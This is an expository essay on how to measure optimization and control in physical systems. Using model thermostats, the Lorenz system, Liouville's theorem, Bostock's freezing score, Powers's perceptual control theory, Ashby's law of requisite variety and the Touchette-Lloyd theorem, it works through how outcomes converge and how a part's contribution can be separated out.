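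With r = 1 and x = 0.2, for example, the forest settles at 80% cover and small disturbances shrink at a rate of 0.8. In a wet climate with a threshold of 20% cover, basin stability over the range from 0 to 100% is 0.8. If the climate dries and the threshold rises to 70%, basin stability drops to 0.3, but the rate of return is still 0.8. The forest would recover identically in both climates if 1% of the land were cleared, but clearing 15% would destroy it only in the dry climate.

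Local and global measures can even move in opposite directions. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 chaotic oscillators that can synchronize. As they made the connections more random, a standard local measure based on linear approximations improved, while basin stability, a global measure, fell roughly exponentially. They conjecture that this conflict helps to explain why brains and power grids are wired more regularly than would be best by the linear measure alone.

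Basin stability does not account for the shape of the basin, which can matter as much as its size. For example, one room might recover from any temperature between 19 and 60 degrees, and another only from temperatures between 10 and 30. Over the range from 0 to 60 degrees, their basin stabilities are about 0.68 and 0.33. Yet if both rooms start at 20 degrees and cool by two degrees, only the second recovers. A review of coupled oscillators, *The Kuramoto model in complex networks* (2015), gives a version of the measure that weights each disturbance by its probability. If disturbances are equally likely to leave the temperature anywhere between 15 and 25 degrees, the first room scores 0.6 and the second scores 1, which reverses their ranking.

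### The size of the target

Flint requires the target set to be small relative to the basin but doesn't give a formula. A natural one, in bits, is

log₂(volume of the basin ÷ volume of the target set).

This too is a global measure. It resembles Yudkowsky's optimization power, but it compares the target with the basin rather than with all possible outcomes, and it doesn't require a ranking.

If the room's target is exactly 20 degrees, it has no width and the result is infinite, so one has to choose a tolerance. With half a degree on either side, the target is 1 degree wide in a basin 40 degrees wide, which gives log₂(40), or about 5.3 bits. The thermostat's speed doesn't affect this result. Every start in the basin is within half a degree of the target after 36 steps if the thermostat removes a tenth of the error at each step, and after 368 steps if it removes a hundredth.

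Measuring size by volume also gives every degree equal weight. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests, for Yudkowsky's measure, weighting states instead by how likely they would be without optimization. If unheated rooms at this time of year were spread evenly between 15 and 25 degrees, the same target would cover a tenth of the probability, and hitting it would count as only 3.3 bits.

The choice of weights is hard to settle. In "Draft: Introduction to optimization", Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, imagines space probes that land on a foggy planet, roll down unseen craters and gather at the bottom. This would greatly surprise an observer who expected flat ground, but not one who knew about the craters. Altair accepts that the measure depends on what the observer assumes. A commenter on "Towards Measures of Optimisation" objects that finding the right default distribution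 is "the entire problem", because it amounts to knowing which outcomes are hard to reach. Flint's other way of grading systems, by the number of dimensions along which one can disturb them, has a similar weakness, since one can always add variables that do nothing.

### A system that converges and diverges

In 1963 Lorenz introduced a simplified model of convection, the circulation in a fluid heated from below. It has three variables:

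dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − βz

The standard parameters of the Lorenz system are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. The system has three fixed points, states at which nothing changes, but all three are unstable at these parameters. Trajectories instead converge on a bounded set, the Lorenz attractor, as *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) shows with a run that starts about a billionth of a unit from one of the fixed points. They then wander around the attractor irregularly and never settle.

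*Lyapunov Exponents of Two Stochastic Lorenz 63 Systems* (2017) cites exponents of 0.9056, 0 and −14.5721 from an earlier calculation with a billion small time steps. *Lyapunov exponents in constrained and unconstrained ordinary differential equations*, which tracks the ellipsoid directly, reports nearly identical values of 0.9053, about 0 and −14.5720. The largest exponent means that a tiny gap grows, on average, by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time.

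The volume rate is the sum of the three slopes in the equations, −σ, −1 and −β, which is −10 − 1 − 8/3, or about −13.67, at every state. The exponents have the same sum, as they should. After one unit of time, a tiny ball of runs is about 2.5 times as long as before but has only about 1/860,000 of its original volume, because it also becomes about two million times thinner in another direction.

The measures disagree about the Lorenz system. Its largest Lyapunov exponent is positive, so small differences between starting states grow, but volumes of states shrink over time, which is why *Hamiltonian Chaos* (2025) classifies it as dissipative. The two global measures, basin stability and target size, classify it the same way as the thermostat. Its basin stability is 1 because nearly every starting state leads to the attractor, and its target size is the smallest possible because the attractor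 has zero volume. The system arguably meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system, with the attractor as its target set. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on agent foundations, accepts that systems with attractors count as optimizers but considers very simple ones uninteresting examples.

The rate at which volume shrinks doesn't show whether the system is chaotic, because it doesn't depend on ρ, the parameter that largely determines how the system behaves. With the other two parameters at their standard values, two of the fixed points are stable when ρ is between 1 and about 24.7. At ρ = 10, typical runs settle into one of two steady circulations, yet volume shrinks at a rate of 13.67, the same as when the system is chaotic.

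The size of the perturbation can also determine whether outcomes converge or diverge. Two runs on the attractor that start a thousandth of a unit apart are typically several units apart after about 10 units of time. If we instead move one of the runs 1,000 units away, it falls back to the attractor, which is less than 100 units across, so the two runs end up less than 100 units apart. By the definitions used so far, the small perturbation leads to divergence and the large one to convergence, even though the system and the outcome variable are the same.

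Other chaotic systems share this behavior with Lorenz's model. Richter (2018), in *Scale-invariance of ruggedness measures in fractal fitness landscapes*, describes chaotic trajectories in general as locally unstable but globally bounded. One of his examples, the Hénon map, has exponents of about 0.42 and −1.62. At each step, gaps grow about 1.5 times larger on average and areas shrink to 30% of their size. Another example is a pair of coupled logistic maps with two positive exponents, about 0.41 and 0.29, so small areas roughly double at each step. Its runs still stay within a bounded region because the map folds the region over and sends different states to the same place.

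### Liouville's theorem

The room and Lorenz's fluid both exchange heat with their surroundings. In a closed mechanical system, such as a collection of particles that interact only with one another and obey Newton's laws, the volume rate is exactly zero.

The full state of such a system includes each particle's position q and momentum p, which is its mass times its velocity. If H is the total energy, the equations of motion are

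dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Each pair of variables contributes ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q to the rate at which volume changes. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so the two terms cancel. A region of starting states can therefore change shape greatly but keeps its volume, a result known as Liouville's theorem.

For example, suppose a 1-kilogram puck is sliding on frictionless ice, with a position between 0 and 1 metre and a velocity between 0 and 1 metre per second. These possible states form a square of area 1. Ten seconds later, the position could be anywhere from 0 to 11 metres, but for any given velocity the possible positions still cover only 1 metre, so the square has become a long slanted strip, also of area 1.

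A ball that settles at the bottom of a valley is consistent with the theorem once we include the molecules of the ball, ground and air, which friction sets in motion. If we describe only the ball, friction makes its volume rate negative. Runs that start on opposite slopes end with the ball in the same place but the molecules in different states. If we could reverse every velocity at the end, the ball in each run would roll back up the slope it started on.

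Convergence in some variables therefore requires differences to persist in others. For example, suppose a rule halves x and doubles y at each step, which leaves areas in the x-y plane unchanged. Two runs that start 1 apart in x and a thousandth apart in y are, after ten steps, about a thousandth apart in x and 1 apart in y. An observer would report strong convergence from x alone but strong divergence from y alone.

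Daniel C argues on these grounds that an agent can make a subsystem converge, but not the whole world. The differences can go into the surroundings as waste heat or into the agent's memory. If the agent already has a record of the subsystem's state, it can also use that record to reset the subsystem, and the differences remain in the record.

This causes trouble for Flint's definition, which applies to closed systems that contain everything involved. Suppose every state in a basin leads into the target set by time T. By Liouville's theorem, those states take up as much volume at time T as they did at the start, and they must all fit inside the target set, so the target set can't be smaller than the basin. For the sealed building site, the states with a finished house, spent fuel and warmer air take up at least as much volume as all the starting states that lead to them. Flint excludes the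 universe because its target set fills almost its entire basin, and by this measure the building site fails for the same reason.

The definition still works if one measures size by the arrangement of the bricks and ignores the heat, as Flint surely intends. It also works if the power source is outside the system, because the system is then no longer closed. Flint's other suggestion, to set a time limit, doesn't help, because Liouville's theorem holds at every moment.

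### Optimization in ergodic systems

A time limit does help with the related puzzle of how optimization, such as building a house, can happen when physical laws often appear to be ergodic. A system is *ergodic* if, over a very long time, a typical run spends time in each region in proportion to that region's size. For a gas of 100 independently moving particles in a box, the arrangements with every particle in the left half make up one part in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In the long run, the gas would spend only that share of its time in such arrangements, wherever it started. An ergodic system therefore can't stay in a small target region forever, which seems to rule out optimization.

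*Defining optimization* resolves this by treating optimization as a temporary property of a trajectory. Ergodicity constrains averages over immense periods, not what happens in the first few months. The building site, with its stocks of food and fuel, starts in an extremely unusual state, and it can spend years as a finished house before it becomes a uniform gas.

The puzzle is less severe for an open system, because it may be ergodic only on its attractor. Richter describes chaotic trajectories as eventually returning close to almost every point of the attractor, but they don't spread over the rest of the state space. Runs of the Lorenz system can therefore stay within a tiny set forever, even though the system never favours one final state within it.

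"Contraction" can refer to any of these quantities, and a claim that optimization contracts the space of possibilities may be true of one and false of another. In the Lorenz system, volume contracts but the gaps between neighbouring runs do not. On the sealed building site, the range of possible states contracts for the bricks but not for the chamber as a whole. Anyone claiming contraction therefore has to name the quantity, the variables it covers, and the size of the perturbations.

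## How can one part's contribution be separated from the system's own tendency to settle?

One can't tell just from a shrinking gap between two runs which part of the system is shrinking it. Suppose the model room leaks heat, so that at each step it also moves a twentieth of the way toward an outdoor temperature of 10 degrees. Two runs that start one degree apart are then about 0.04 degrees apart after 20 steps. But with the thermostat unplugged, the leak would still have reduced the gap to 0.36 degrees. To work out the thermostat's share, one needs a *baseline*, which is what would have happened without the part or response whose contribution one is measuring.

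In 2022, J Bostock, who writes about agent foundations, proposed a measure whose baseline is a run in which the part can't respond to the perturbation. The score is positive if the part's response brings runs closer together than in the baseline, and negative if it drives them further apart.

### Freezing the thermostat

Bostock's measure compares an undisturbed run with two disturbed ones. In the *live* run, an experimenter makes a small change to an earlier variable and everything downstream responds, including the part A whose contribution is in question. The *frozen* run begins with the same change, but the experimenter forces A through exactly the values it had in the undisturbed run. The live gap is the difference between the live and undisturbed runs in some later variable, and the frozen gap is the difference between the frozen and undisturbed runs. Then

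score of A = −ln |live gap ÷ frozen gap|,

in the limit of a vanishingly small change. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A positive score means that A's response removes variation. Bostock describes a negative score as something like "amplification". If A doesn't respond to the change at all, the two gaps are equal and the score is zero.

In the model room without the leak, the undisturbed run starts at 15 degrees and the disturbed runs at 16. As before, the live gap is 0.12 degrees after 20 steps. If the thermostat instead repeats the heating from the undisturbed run, the room warms by 4.39 degrees in every run, so the frozen gap stays at one degree. The score is −ln 0.12, or about 2.1 nats.

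A thermostat wired backwards cools rooms that are too cold and heats rooms that are too warm. Each step then multiplies the error by 1.1, so the one-degree gap grows to 6.7 degrees. The frozen gap remains one degree, because the recorded heating or cooling is the same whatever the starting temperature. The score is about −1.9 nats.

In the leaky room, the live gap shrinks by 3.25 nats. The frozen gap shrinks by 1.03 nats because of the leak, and the remaining 2.22 nats are the thermostat's score. This separates the thermostat's contribution from the room's own tendency to settle. But the scores of different parts don't always add up to the total. If we freeze the heat flow through the leak instead, the leak scores 1.14 nats, and the two scores add up to about 3.4 nats rather than 3.25.

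Bostock wanted to avoid comparing an optimizer with a "null" action or with its absence, because the answer depends on which null action is chosen. For example, a room "without" its thermostat might have the heater off and stay at 15 degrees, or have the heater stuck at its first setting and reach 25. In both cases, though, a one-degree gap between starting temperatures remains one degree. Freezing makes the choice definite by using what the part did in the undisturbed run. Bostock also wanted a definition that would cover a single action, work in a fully deterministic universe and make no reference to absolute time.

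An earlier version compared probabilities instead of individual runs. In its example, equal numbers of rooms are hot, warm and cold, and each thermostat can cool its room, heat it or leave it alone. If each thermostat has the right setting for its room, all the rooms are warm one step later. Shuffling the settings among the rooms leaves hot, warm and cold rooms equally common. The combined state of room and thermostat has an entropy of 1.6 bits with matched settings and 2.7 bits with shuffled ones, so Bostock credited the matching with 1.1 bits. But this result depended on the starting probabilities, and the same calculation gave zero when the thermostats started out unrelated to their rooms.

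The version with individual runs worked better. Bostock simulated a thermostat that has a target of 25 degrees and reads the temperature one step late, in a room that starts at 35 degrees. Doubling the thermostat's strength k from 0.01 to 0.02 raised its score after 1,000 steps from about 10 nats to about 20. Adding very large swings in temperature didn't change the score, because the swings shifted all three runs equally.

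For the same reason, the score doesn't measure how close the room gets to its set point. With the constant draught described earlier, the model room settles at 10 degrees, not 20, but its thermostat still scores 2.1 nats. Bostock suggested in a 2023 summary that scores seem to be high when the thermostat "gets what it wants". The draughty room is a counterexample, though only because the model thermostat can deliver unlimited heat. A thermostat running at full power against the draught would score zero.

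### A thermostat with limited power

Bostock studied this limit. Suppose the model thermostat can heat or cool the room by at most 0.3 degrees per step. Starting from 15 degrees, it runs at full power for seven steps, which brings the room to 17.1. It then removes a tenth of the remaining error per step, as before. The thermostat's score is zero for the first seven steps, because a slightly warmer room would have received the same 0.3 degrees. Over the next 13 steps the score rises to about 1.4 nats.

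The thermostat therefore scores zero when it is running at full power, because the score measures the response to a vanishingly small change. A large change reveals the thermostat's contribution, even though both runs begin at full power. If the room starts at 25 degrees instead of 15, the thermostat cools it, and the 10-degree gap between the runs shrinks to about 1.5 degrees after 20 steps. With the thermostat frozen, the gap would still be 10 degrees.

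Bostock recovered this larger effect by adding up small ones. The fraction of a small difference that the thermostat removes is 1 − (live gap ÷ frozen gap). Integrating this fraction over a range of starting temperatures gives the total number of degrees by which the thermostat narrows that range. For a thermostat that can change the temperature by one degree per unit of time, with a target of 25 and starting temperatures from 5 to 45, the integral after 10 units was about 19.96. This is very close to the expected 20, since the thermostat can warm the coldest room to 15 and cool the hottest to 35, reducing the range from 40 degrees to 20. Halving the maximum power halved the result to 9.98. Halving the width of the band in which the thermostat works below full power changed the original result only to 19.61.

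The integral, like basin stability, depends on the chosen range. The score doesn't require a range, but like a Lyapunov exponent it can't show what lies beyond the current run, such as a temperature at which the boiler would fail.

### Scores in the Lorenz system

Bostock next applied the measure to the Lorenz system, which has no obvious controller. One can treat the variable x as the part, change the initial value of y slightly, and follow the resulting gaps in y and z. At ρ = 0.8, every run settles at the single fixed point, x = y = z = 0. Yet x had negative scores for y and z. Bostock found the mathematics hard to interpret and settled on the idea that changes in the variables somehow compound one another.

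Near the fixed point, if x stays frozen at zero, a gap in y shrinks as e⁻ᵗ and is down to 0.7% of its original size after five units of time. If x can respond, it takes up part of the gap and later passes it back to y, so about 37% of the gap remains after the same time. The score is about −4 nats. "Amplification" is a misleading name for this, because the gap shrinks in both cases and x only slows the settling.

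When Bostock changed the initial value of z instead, the live and frozen gaps briefly had opposite signs. Their ratio was then negative, so its logarithm was complex. The absolute value in the formula above fixes this. The change of sign can be harmless. If a thermostat overcorrects with k = 1.5, a room that starts one degree warmer than another is half a degree colder after one step. But in a system that changes continuously, a gap has to pass through zero to change sign. The score is infinitely positive when the live gap is zero and infinitely negative when the frozen gap is zero, and neither value is very informative about x.

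In the chaotic case, ρ = 28, the scores fluctuated enormously but tended to become more negative. The equations explain the trend. If x follows its recorded course, small gaps v in y and w in z obey

dv/dt = −v − xw and dw/dt = xv − βw.

The terms containing x cancel in the time derivative of v² + w², leaving −2v² − 2βw². Since β is greater than 1, the distance √(v² + w²) shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ, even though x moves chaotically. The live gap grows on average at the rate of the largest Lyapunov exponent, about 0.9, so a score based on this distance falls by at least 1.9 nats per unit of time on average. Separate scores for y and z also jump whenever one of their gaps passes through zero.

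Freezing y instead of x also stops the divergence. Gaps in x shrink as e⁻¹⁰ᵗ, and gaps in z then die away as well. From either test alone, we would attribute the divergence to the frozen variable, but x and y produce it together, so it would be wrong to conclude that x alone is the amplifier.

Two of Bostock's checks were more reassuring. When Bostock froze x for only the first 10 units of time, the freeze appeared to have a limited effect on the scores afterward. That is the expected result, because the live and frozen gaps grow at the same average rate once the freeze ends. The scores also stayed mostly the same when the initial change was 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷, so they seem to be well defined even when the system is chaotic.

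### What counts as the part?

A ball settling in a bowl is a harder test because the bowl has no target. Suppose the bowl is full of thick syrup and the wall moves the ball a tenth of the remaining distance to the bottom at each step. The ball then follows the same equation as the model room.

Suppose we treat the wall's force as the part and freeze it. A ball that starts one centimetre closer to the bottom then receives the same pushes as the original ball and ends one centimetre from where the original did. The live gap is 0.12 centimetres, so the bowl scores 2.1 nats, the same as the thermostat. Now suppose we freeze only the wall's position. The wall didn't move in the undisturbed run, so holding it still doesn't change how it pushes the ball. The live and frozen gaps are therefore equal, and the score is zero.

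Freezing only the thermostat's position in the room also gives zero. The measure requires a list of the variables that make up the part, and its result for the bowl depends on whether the list includes the force.

One possible rule is to freeze only variables that an experimenter could set separately from the thing being controlled. An experimenter can easily disconnect a heater from its thermostat and feed it a recording of an earlier day's settings. But the force from the bowl's wall depends on the positions of the wall and the ball, so changing it separately would require replacing the bowl with a machine that pushes balls. Under this rule, the thermostat scores 2.1 and the bowl scores zero, as most people would want. According to *Defining optimization*, there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". Agreement with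 clear cases like these is therefore one of the few ways to check a proposed measure.

The rule can give a misleading score for a large block of stone. Suppose the stone is in a room without a thermostat, and the air and the stone each move a tenth of the way toward the other's temperature at every step. If we warm the air by one degree, half of the extra heat ends up in the stone, and the live gap in air temperature is about 0.51 degrees after 20 steps. We could certainly set the stone's temperature separately, but if we freeze it, the stone absorbs heat without warming up, and the frozen gap falls to 0.12 degrees. The stone then scores −1.4 nats, which would make it an amplifier even though it halved the disturbance. If we instead freeze the flow of heat between the stone and the air, the frozen gap is one degree and the stone scores +0.7 nats, so even the sign of the score depends on what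 we freeze.

Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, reaches a related conclusion about the Watt governor, a device for regulating steam engines. As the engine speeds up, two balls on a rotating spindle swing outward and partly close the steam valve. If the engine slows because a mill owner connects another loom, the balls drop and the valve lets in more steam. The governor is a textbook example of control by negative feedback, but Weinberger argues that its feedback doesn't distinguish it from simpler stabilizing processes. His example of a simpler process is a bathtub with the tap running, which settles in the same way as the open water tank. As with the bowl, Bostock's measure depends on what we freeze, giving the drain a positive score if we freeze the outflow and zero if we freeze the size of the hole.

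Weinberger also points out that the engine's speed still varies slightly with the workload when the governor is running, and thinks it is better to describe the governor as matching the supply of steam to a varying demand. Fixing the speed from outside would destroy that function by leaving the governor with nothing to respond to, so one should freeze the valve instead to measure the governor's contribution.

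### The test for the controlled variable

Psychologists were using a similar comparison long before Bostock. In William Powers's perceptual control theory, behaviour is a way of controlling what one perceives. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes an organism and its environment with two equations. The first gives the organism's output as a function of its sensory input. The second gives that input as the sum of an effect of the output and an effect of outside disturbances. The traditional stimulus-response account is the special case in which the output has no effect on the input.

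In a simple linear version, let r be the level at which the organism keeps its input, which Powers calls the reference signal, and let G be the strength of its response. Then

output = G × (r − input) and input = output + disturbance.

Solving the two equations gives

input = (G × r + disturbance) ÷ (1 + G).

With G = 9, a disturbance of 10 units changes the input by one unit. If the output were frozen, the input would change by all 10, so Bostock's score is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

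For Powers, the reference signal is the organism's purpose, and an observer can find it only indirectly, by finding the state in which the organism prefers its input to be. He partly blamed the failure of cybernetics in psychology on a preoccupation with output. Control systems control what they sense, and the other effects of their behaviour are side effects that may matter only to an observer. If someone puts a lamp next to a thermostat, the thermostat will keep its sensor at 20 degrees while the rest of the room gets cold. A tester who used the average room temperature as the outcome variable might well conclude that the thermostat wasn't controlling anything.

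The *test for the controlled variable* is a way to find out what a person or animal is controlling. The tester disturbs a variable and compares how much it varies with how much it would have varied without any response. In Mindreadings' *Nature of Control*, a demonstration by the psychologist Richard Marken, the user moves a computer mouse to try to keep a cursor under a target while a hidden disturbance pushes the cursor around the screen. The baseline is how much the distance between the cursor and the target would have varied if the user had done nothing.

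The tester doesn't need to know the user's goal. If the user decides to keep the cursor about an inch to the right of the target, the average error is large, but the distance still varies much less than expected. When control is good, the mouse's correlation with the invisible disturbance is typically stronger than −0.99, but its correlation with the cursor is usually between −0.2 and 0.2. Someone who looked only for a relation between what the user sees and what the user does would therefore find almost none.

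Another demonstration on Mindreadings calculates a stability factor,

S = 1 − (observed variance ÷ expected variance).

S is close to 1 if the user controls the variable well and close to 0 if the user does not control it. In the linear example with G = 9, the response reduces the variation to a tenth and the variance to a hundredth, so S is 0.99. In cases like this, Bostock's score is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of expected to observed variance, so the two measures contain the same information.

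The user of this demonstration has to keep a rectangle the same "size" as a circle by adjusting its width as its height changes. "Size" could mean area or perimeter, and S is supposed to show which one the user is controlling. But controlling one also steadies the other. Suppose the height is 8, 10 or 12.5 equally often, and the user keeps the area at exactly 100 by making the width 12.5, 10 or 8. The perimeter is then always 40 or 41, whereas it would have ranged from 36 to 45 if the width had stayed at 10. The area's S is 1, but the perimeter's is 0.98, even though the user isn't trying to control it. A high S therefore doesn't prove that the user is controlling a variable, so one has to look for the variable with the *highest* S.

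The outcome variable that seems obvious can be the wrong one. In one experiment, two people used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down to one side of it. Both did worse when the target was further to the side. A simulated controller of the angle between cursor and target reproduced this decline and explained 99% of the variation in performance. A simulated controller of vertical distance, which most researchers would assume the participants were controlling, explained 51%. Two participants are very few, but the result suggests that the choice of outcome variable needs testing too.

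Marken's *The Test for the Controlled Variable* describes a game in which one mouse moves three characters at once, and the player secretly chooses one to steer around a stream of donuts. A separate disturbance also moves each character. The computer identifies the player's choice by finding the character whose movements correlate least with its disturbance. Suppose the disturbances are independent and equally large, and the player cancels one perfectly. Ignoring the movements needed to dodge the donuts, the chosen character's correlation is zero, while the other two have correlations of about 0.71. In Mindreadings' *Detection of Intention*, three cars follow a red one, but only one is tailing it deliberately, and an observer can't tell which until someone changes the red car's route.

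These tests work well partly because it is clear what doing nothing means for someone holding a mouse. It is less clear for the ball in the bowl. If the baseline is a flat table, the ball's position varies much less than expected, so S is high. Powers can exclude the bowl because it doesn't sense anything, and his theory applies to systems that control what they sense. But we know that from how the bowl works, not from the variances.

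### Typical runs and robust ones

Altair has drafted several measures that use other baselines. One, *counterfactual optimization*, compares a run with the system's typical behaviour. It equals the bits of optimization the run gains from start to end, given a ranking of the possible states, minus the average gain over a chosen set of starting states.

If we rank the model room's temperatures by closeness to 20 degrees, as before, 20 steps add about 3 bits from every starting temperature except 20. The average gain is therefore also 3 bits, and the run's counterfactual optimization is zero. This measure doesn't capture the thermostat's contribution because every run in the comparison has a working thermostat. If half of the starting states had broken thermostats that left the temperature unchanged, the average gain would be 1.5 bits, and a run with a working thermostat would have a counterfactual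 optimization of 1.5 bits.

Altair suggested this kind of measure would let us discuss bottle caps more precisely. If uncapped bottles lose their water and fall in the ranking, a capped bottle scores above zero by staying as it was. A commenter was surprised by the example and thought a bottle cap fails to be an optimizer for a different reason: it stops keeping the water in if someone changes its environment. That seems right, since being better than the alternative doesn't imply being able to cope with interference.

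Altair proposed measuring *robustness* by how much of the starting state one can change before a run stops achieving impressive optimization. His example comes from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A *glider* is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and a *glider gun* is a larger one that keeps producing gliders. One would rank states by the number of gliders, flip one cell of the starting grid at a time, run each altered grid for 1,000 generations and plot how much each flip reduces the number of gliders. Altair expected most flips either to make no difference or to destroy the gun, leaving almost no gliders, but he had not yet run the calculation.

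In systems with continuous variables, one could instead calculate how sensitive the optimization is to a small change in each variable. Altair doubted that a single number could summarize the results, partly because a particle's position and momentum have different units. He preferred to start from a probability distribution over possible disturbances and look at the whole range of outcomes.

Altair also proposed a way to locate an optimizer inside a larger system. If changing certain cells destroys the optimization, the optimizer is probably in those cells. Some optimizers may have no such location. Altair regards evolution as one of these, because destroying any one square mile of the Earth's surface wouldn't stop life from spreading back over it. The method can also pick out the wrong cells. Flipping some empty cells could create a pattern that travels across the grid and destroys the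 gun, but it would be odd to call those cells part of the gun.

A thermostat's power cable poses the same problem. Cutting the cable stops the room from returning to its set point, so Altair's method would count the cable as part of the optimizer. Bostock's method would not, if we treat the cable's voltage as the part. The voltage is the same whether the room starts at 15 degrees or 16, so freezing it changes nothing and the cable scores zero. Freezing can therefore distinguish a part that responds to a disturbance from one that the system merely needs in order to work. It might also answer Filan's puzzle about the liver, because the liver probably does very little to make up for lost income when a person loses a job.

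## How much information does convergence require?

Bostock's score is zero for a part that can't respond to the disturbance, and a part can respond only if some trace of the disturbance reaches it. A thermostat can't correct for an open window if its sensor is in another building. A result from cybernetics in the 1950s and another from information theory in 2000 build on this observation to set a limit on how far outcomes can converge for a given amount of sensing.

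Both measure uncertainty by *entropy*. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = the sum over all x of p(x) × log₂(1 ÷ p(x)).

The entropy of a variable with equally likely values is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a room that is equally likely to be at any of eight temperatures has 3 bits. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. A thermometer that shows only whether the room is in the warmer or colder half of its eight temperatures leaves four possibilities. This reduces the entropy from 3 bits to 2, so the reading and the temperature have 1 bit of mutual information.

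### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby presents regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance D determines the row, the regulator R selects a column based on that row, and the resulting cell gives the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so under any fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes.

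Suppose the table has eight rows and two columns. An outcome appears at most once in each column, so R can reach it from at most two rows. Eight rows therefore need at least four outcomes. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, R cannot reduce the number of outcomes below r/c.

For example, suppose the weather warms a room by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 degrees, all equally likely, and R can either do nothing or cool the room by 4 degrees. If R cools the room whenever it has warmed by at least 4 degrees, the room ends 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees above where it started. This reduces the uncertainty about the room's temperature from 3 bits to 2. R can't remove more than 1 bit with these two responses, because a choice between them contains at most 1 bit. To bring the room to the same temperature every time, R would need eight responses.

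Ashby calls this the law of requisite variety and sums it up as "only variety can destroy variety". The law concerns the number of outcomes, not the distances between them. If R could cool the room by only 1 degree, it could still halve the number of outcomes by doing so after every odd-numbered disturbance, which leaves 0, 2, 4 and 6. But the widest gap between runs would shrink from 7 degrees to only 6, rather than to 3.

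Varied responses don't help if they have nothing to do with the disturbance. If R decides by tossing a coin whether to cool the room by 4 degrees, the entropy of the outcome rises from 3 bits to 3.5. Ashby also proves a version of the law in terms of entropy, which covers this case:

H(outcome) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R given D)].

The part in square brackets is the mutual information between response and disturbance. It is zero for the coin-tosser and equals the entropy of R only when the disturbance completely determines the response.

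Ashby thought his scheme was equivalent to Sommerhoff's directive correlation. In the example of the house and its furnace, the law adds that the furnace needs a minimum number of settings. If ten kinds of night would each leave the house at a different temperature under any fixed setting, the furnace needs at least ten settings to make every morning equally warm, and enough information to choose between them. In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect faces ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in any second. The dangers therefore amount to at most 10 bits a second. The insect's optic nerve has 100 fibres that each carry 20 bits a second, so the law doesn't rule out a complete defence.

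The assumption about columns often fails, since thick walls can keep out much of the weather without any response. Ashby allows for this by subtracting a constant. In the notation of Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, where V is variety in bits, E is the outcome and K is the reduction due to such buffering,

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

If the walls halve the number of outcomes under any fixed response, K is 1 bit, and two responses could then reduce eight disturbances to two outcomes. The law follows from counting the cells of a table, so no new device could break it, as Ashby points out. An experiment can only show what the table is for a particular system.

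### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

At MIT, Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a similar limit for controllers in general. Let X be the state of a system, C the controller's action and X′ the state after the action. The mutual information I(X;C) is zero for an open-loop controller, which ignores the state, and positive for a closed-loop one. The theorem is

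H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that an open-loop controller could achieve with the same set of actions, from any starting distribution. Each bit of information can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what the best open-loop controller could remove. Ashby's inequality has the same form, with K in place of ΔH_open.

A later proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) sorts the runs by the controller's action. In the weather example, R does nothing in one group of runs and cools the room by 4 degrees in the other. Each group contains four equally likely starting states, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Sorting therefore accounts for 1 of the original 3 bits, and that 1 bit is the mutual information between action and state.

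Within a group the action never varies, so it can't do better than an open-loop controller would do on that group alone. Doing nothing leaves the 2 bits unchanged, and so does subtracting 4 degrees from every state. The last step is to put the groups back together. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is, on average, at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does. In symbols,

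H(X′) ≥ H(X′ given C) ≥ H(X given C) − ΔH_open,

and subtracting each side from H(X) gives the theorem. In the example, both groups end on the same four temperatures, so combining them adds no uncertainty and 2 bits remain.

### Leave, flip and reset

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a system with two states, 0 and 1. Suppose these are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit, and the controller can only leave the state alone or flip it. The two states stay equally likely if the controller always leaves the state alone, always flips it, or tosses a coin to decide, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that reads the state can flip it only when it is 1, so the system always ends at 0. This removes the whole bit of entropy, and the action shares exactly 1 bit of information with the original state, the least the theorem permits for that reduction.

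The bit has only moved from the system into the controller's record, as in Daniel C's argument about an agent's memory. Touchette and Lloyd's original proof relies on tracking such transfers, and treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system with constant total entropy.

Now suppose the controller also has the action "reset to 0", which sends both states to 0. A controller that always resets removes the whole bit without reading the state. ΔH_open is now 1 bit, so the required information is zero. An observer who saw only the states before and after couldn't distinguish this controller from the one that reads and flips. The observer can't tell whether the convergence required sensing without knowing which actions were available.

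The theorem gives only a minimum, so it can also fail to reveal sensing that does occur. If a controller reads the state and flips it even though a reset is available, it uses a full bit of information, while the theorem requires none.

### Thermometers and chaotic maps

For starting temperatures between 0 and 40 degrees, the thermostat in the model room removes about 3 bits of entropy in 20 steps. A fixed heating schedule would warm every run equally and remove none, so ΔH_open is zero. The thermostat's heating must therefore carry at least 3 bits of information about the starting temperature. A thermometer that distinguishes eight bands, each 5 degrees wide, could supply that much. If a controller moves the middle of the current band to 20 degrees, the room always ends between 17.5 and 22.5 degrees. Touchette and Lloyd show that controllers of this kind reach the theorem's limit exactly.

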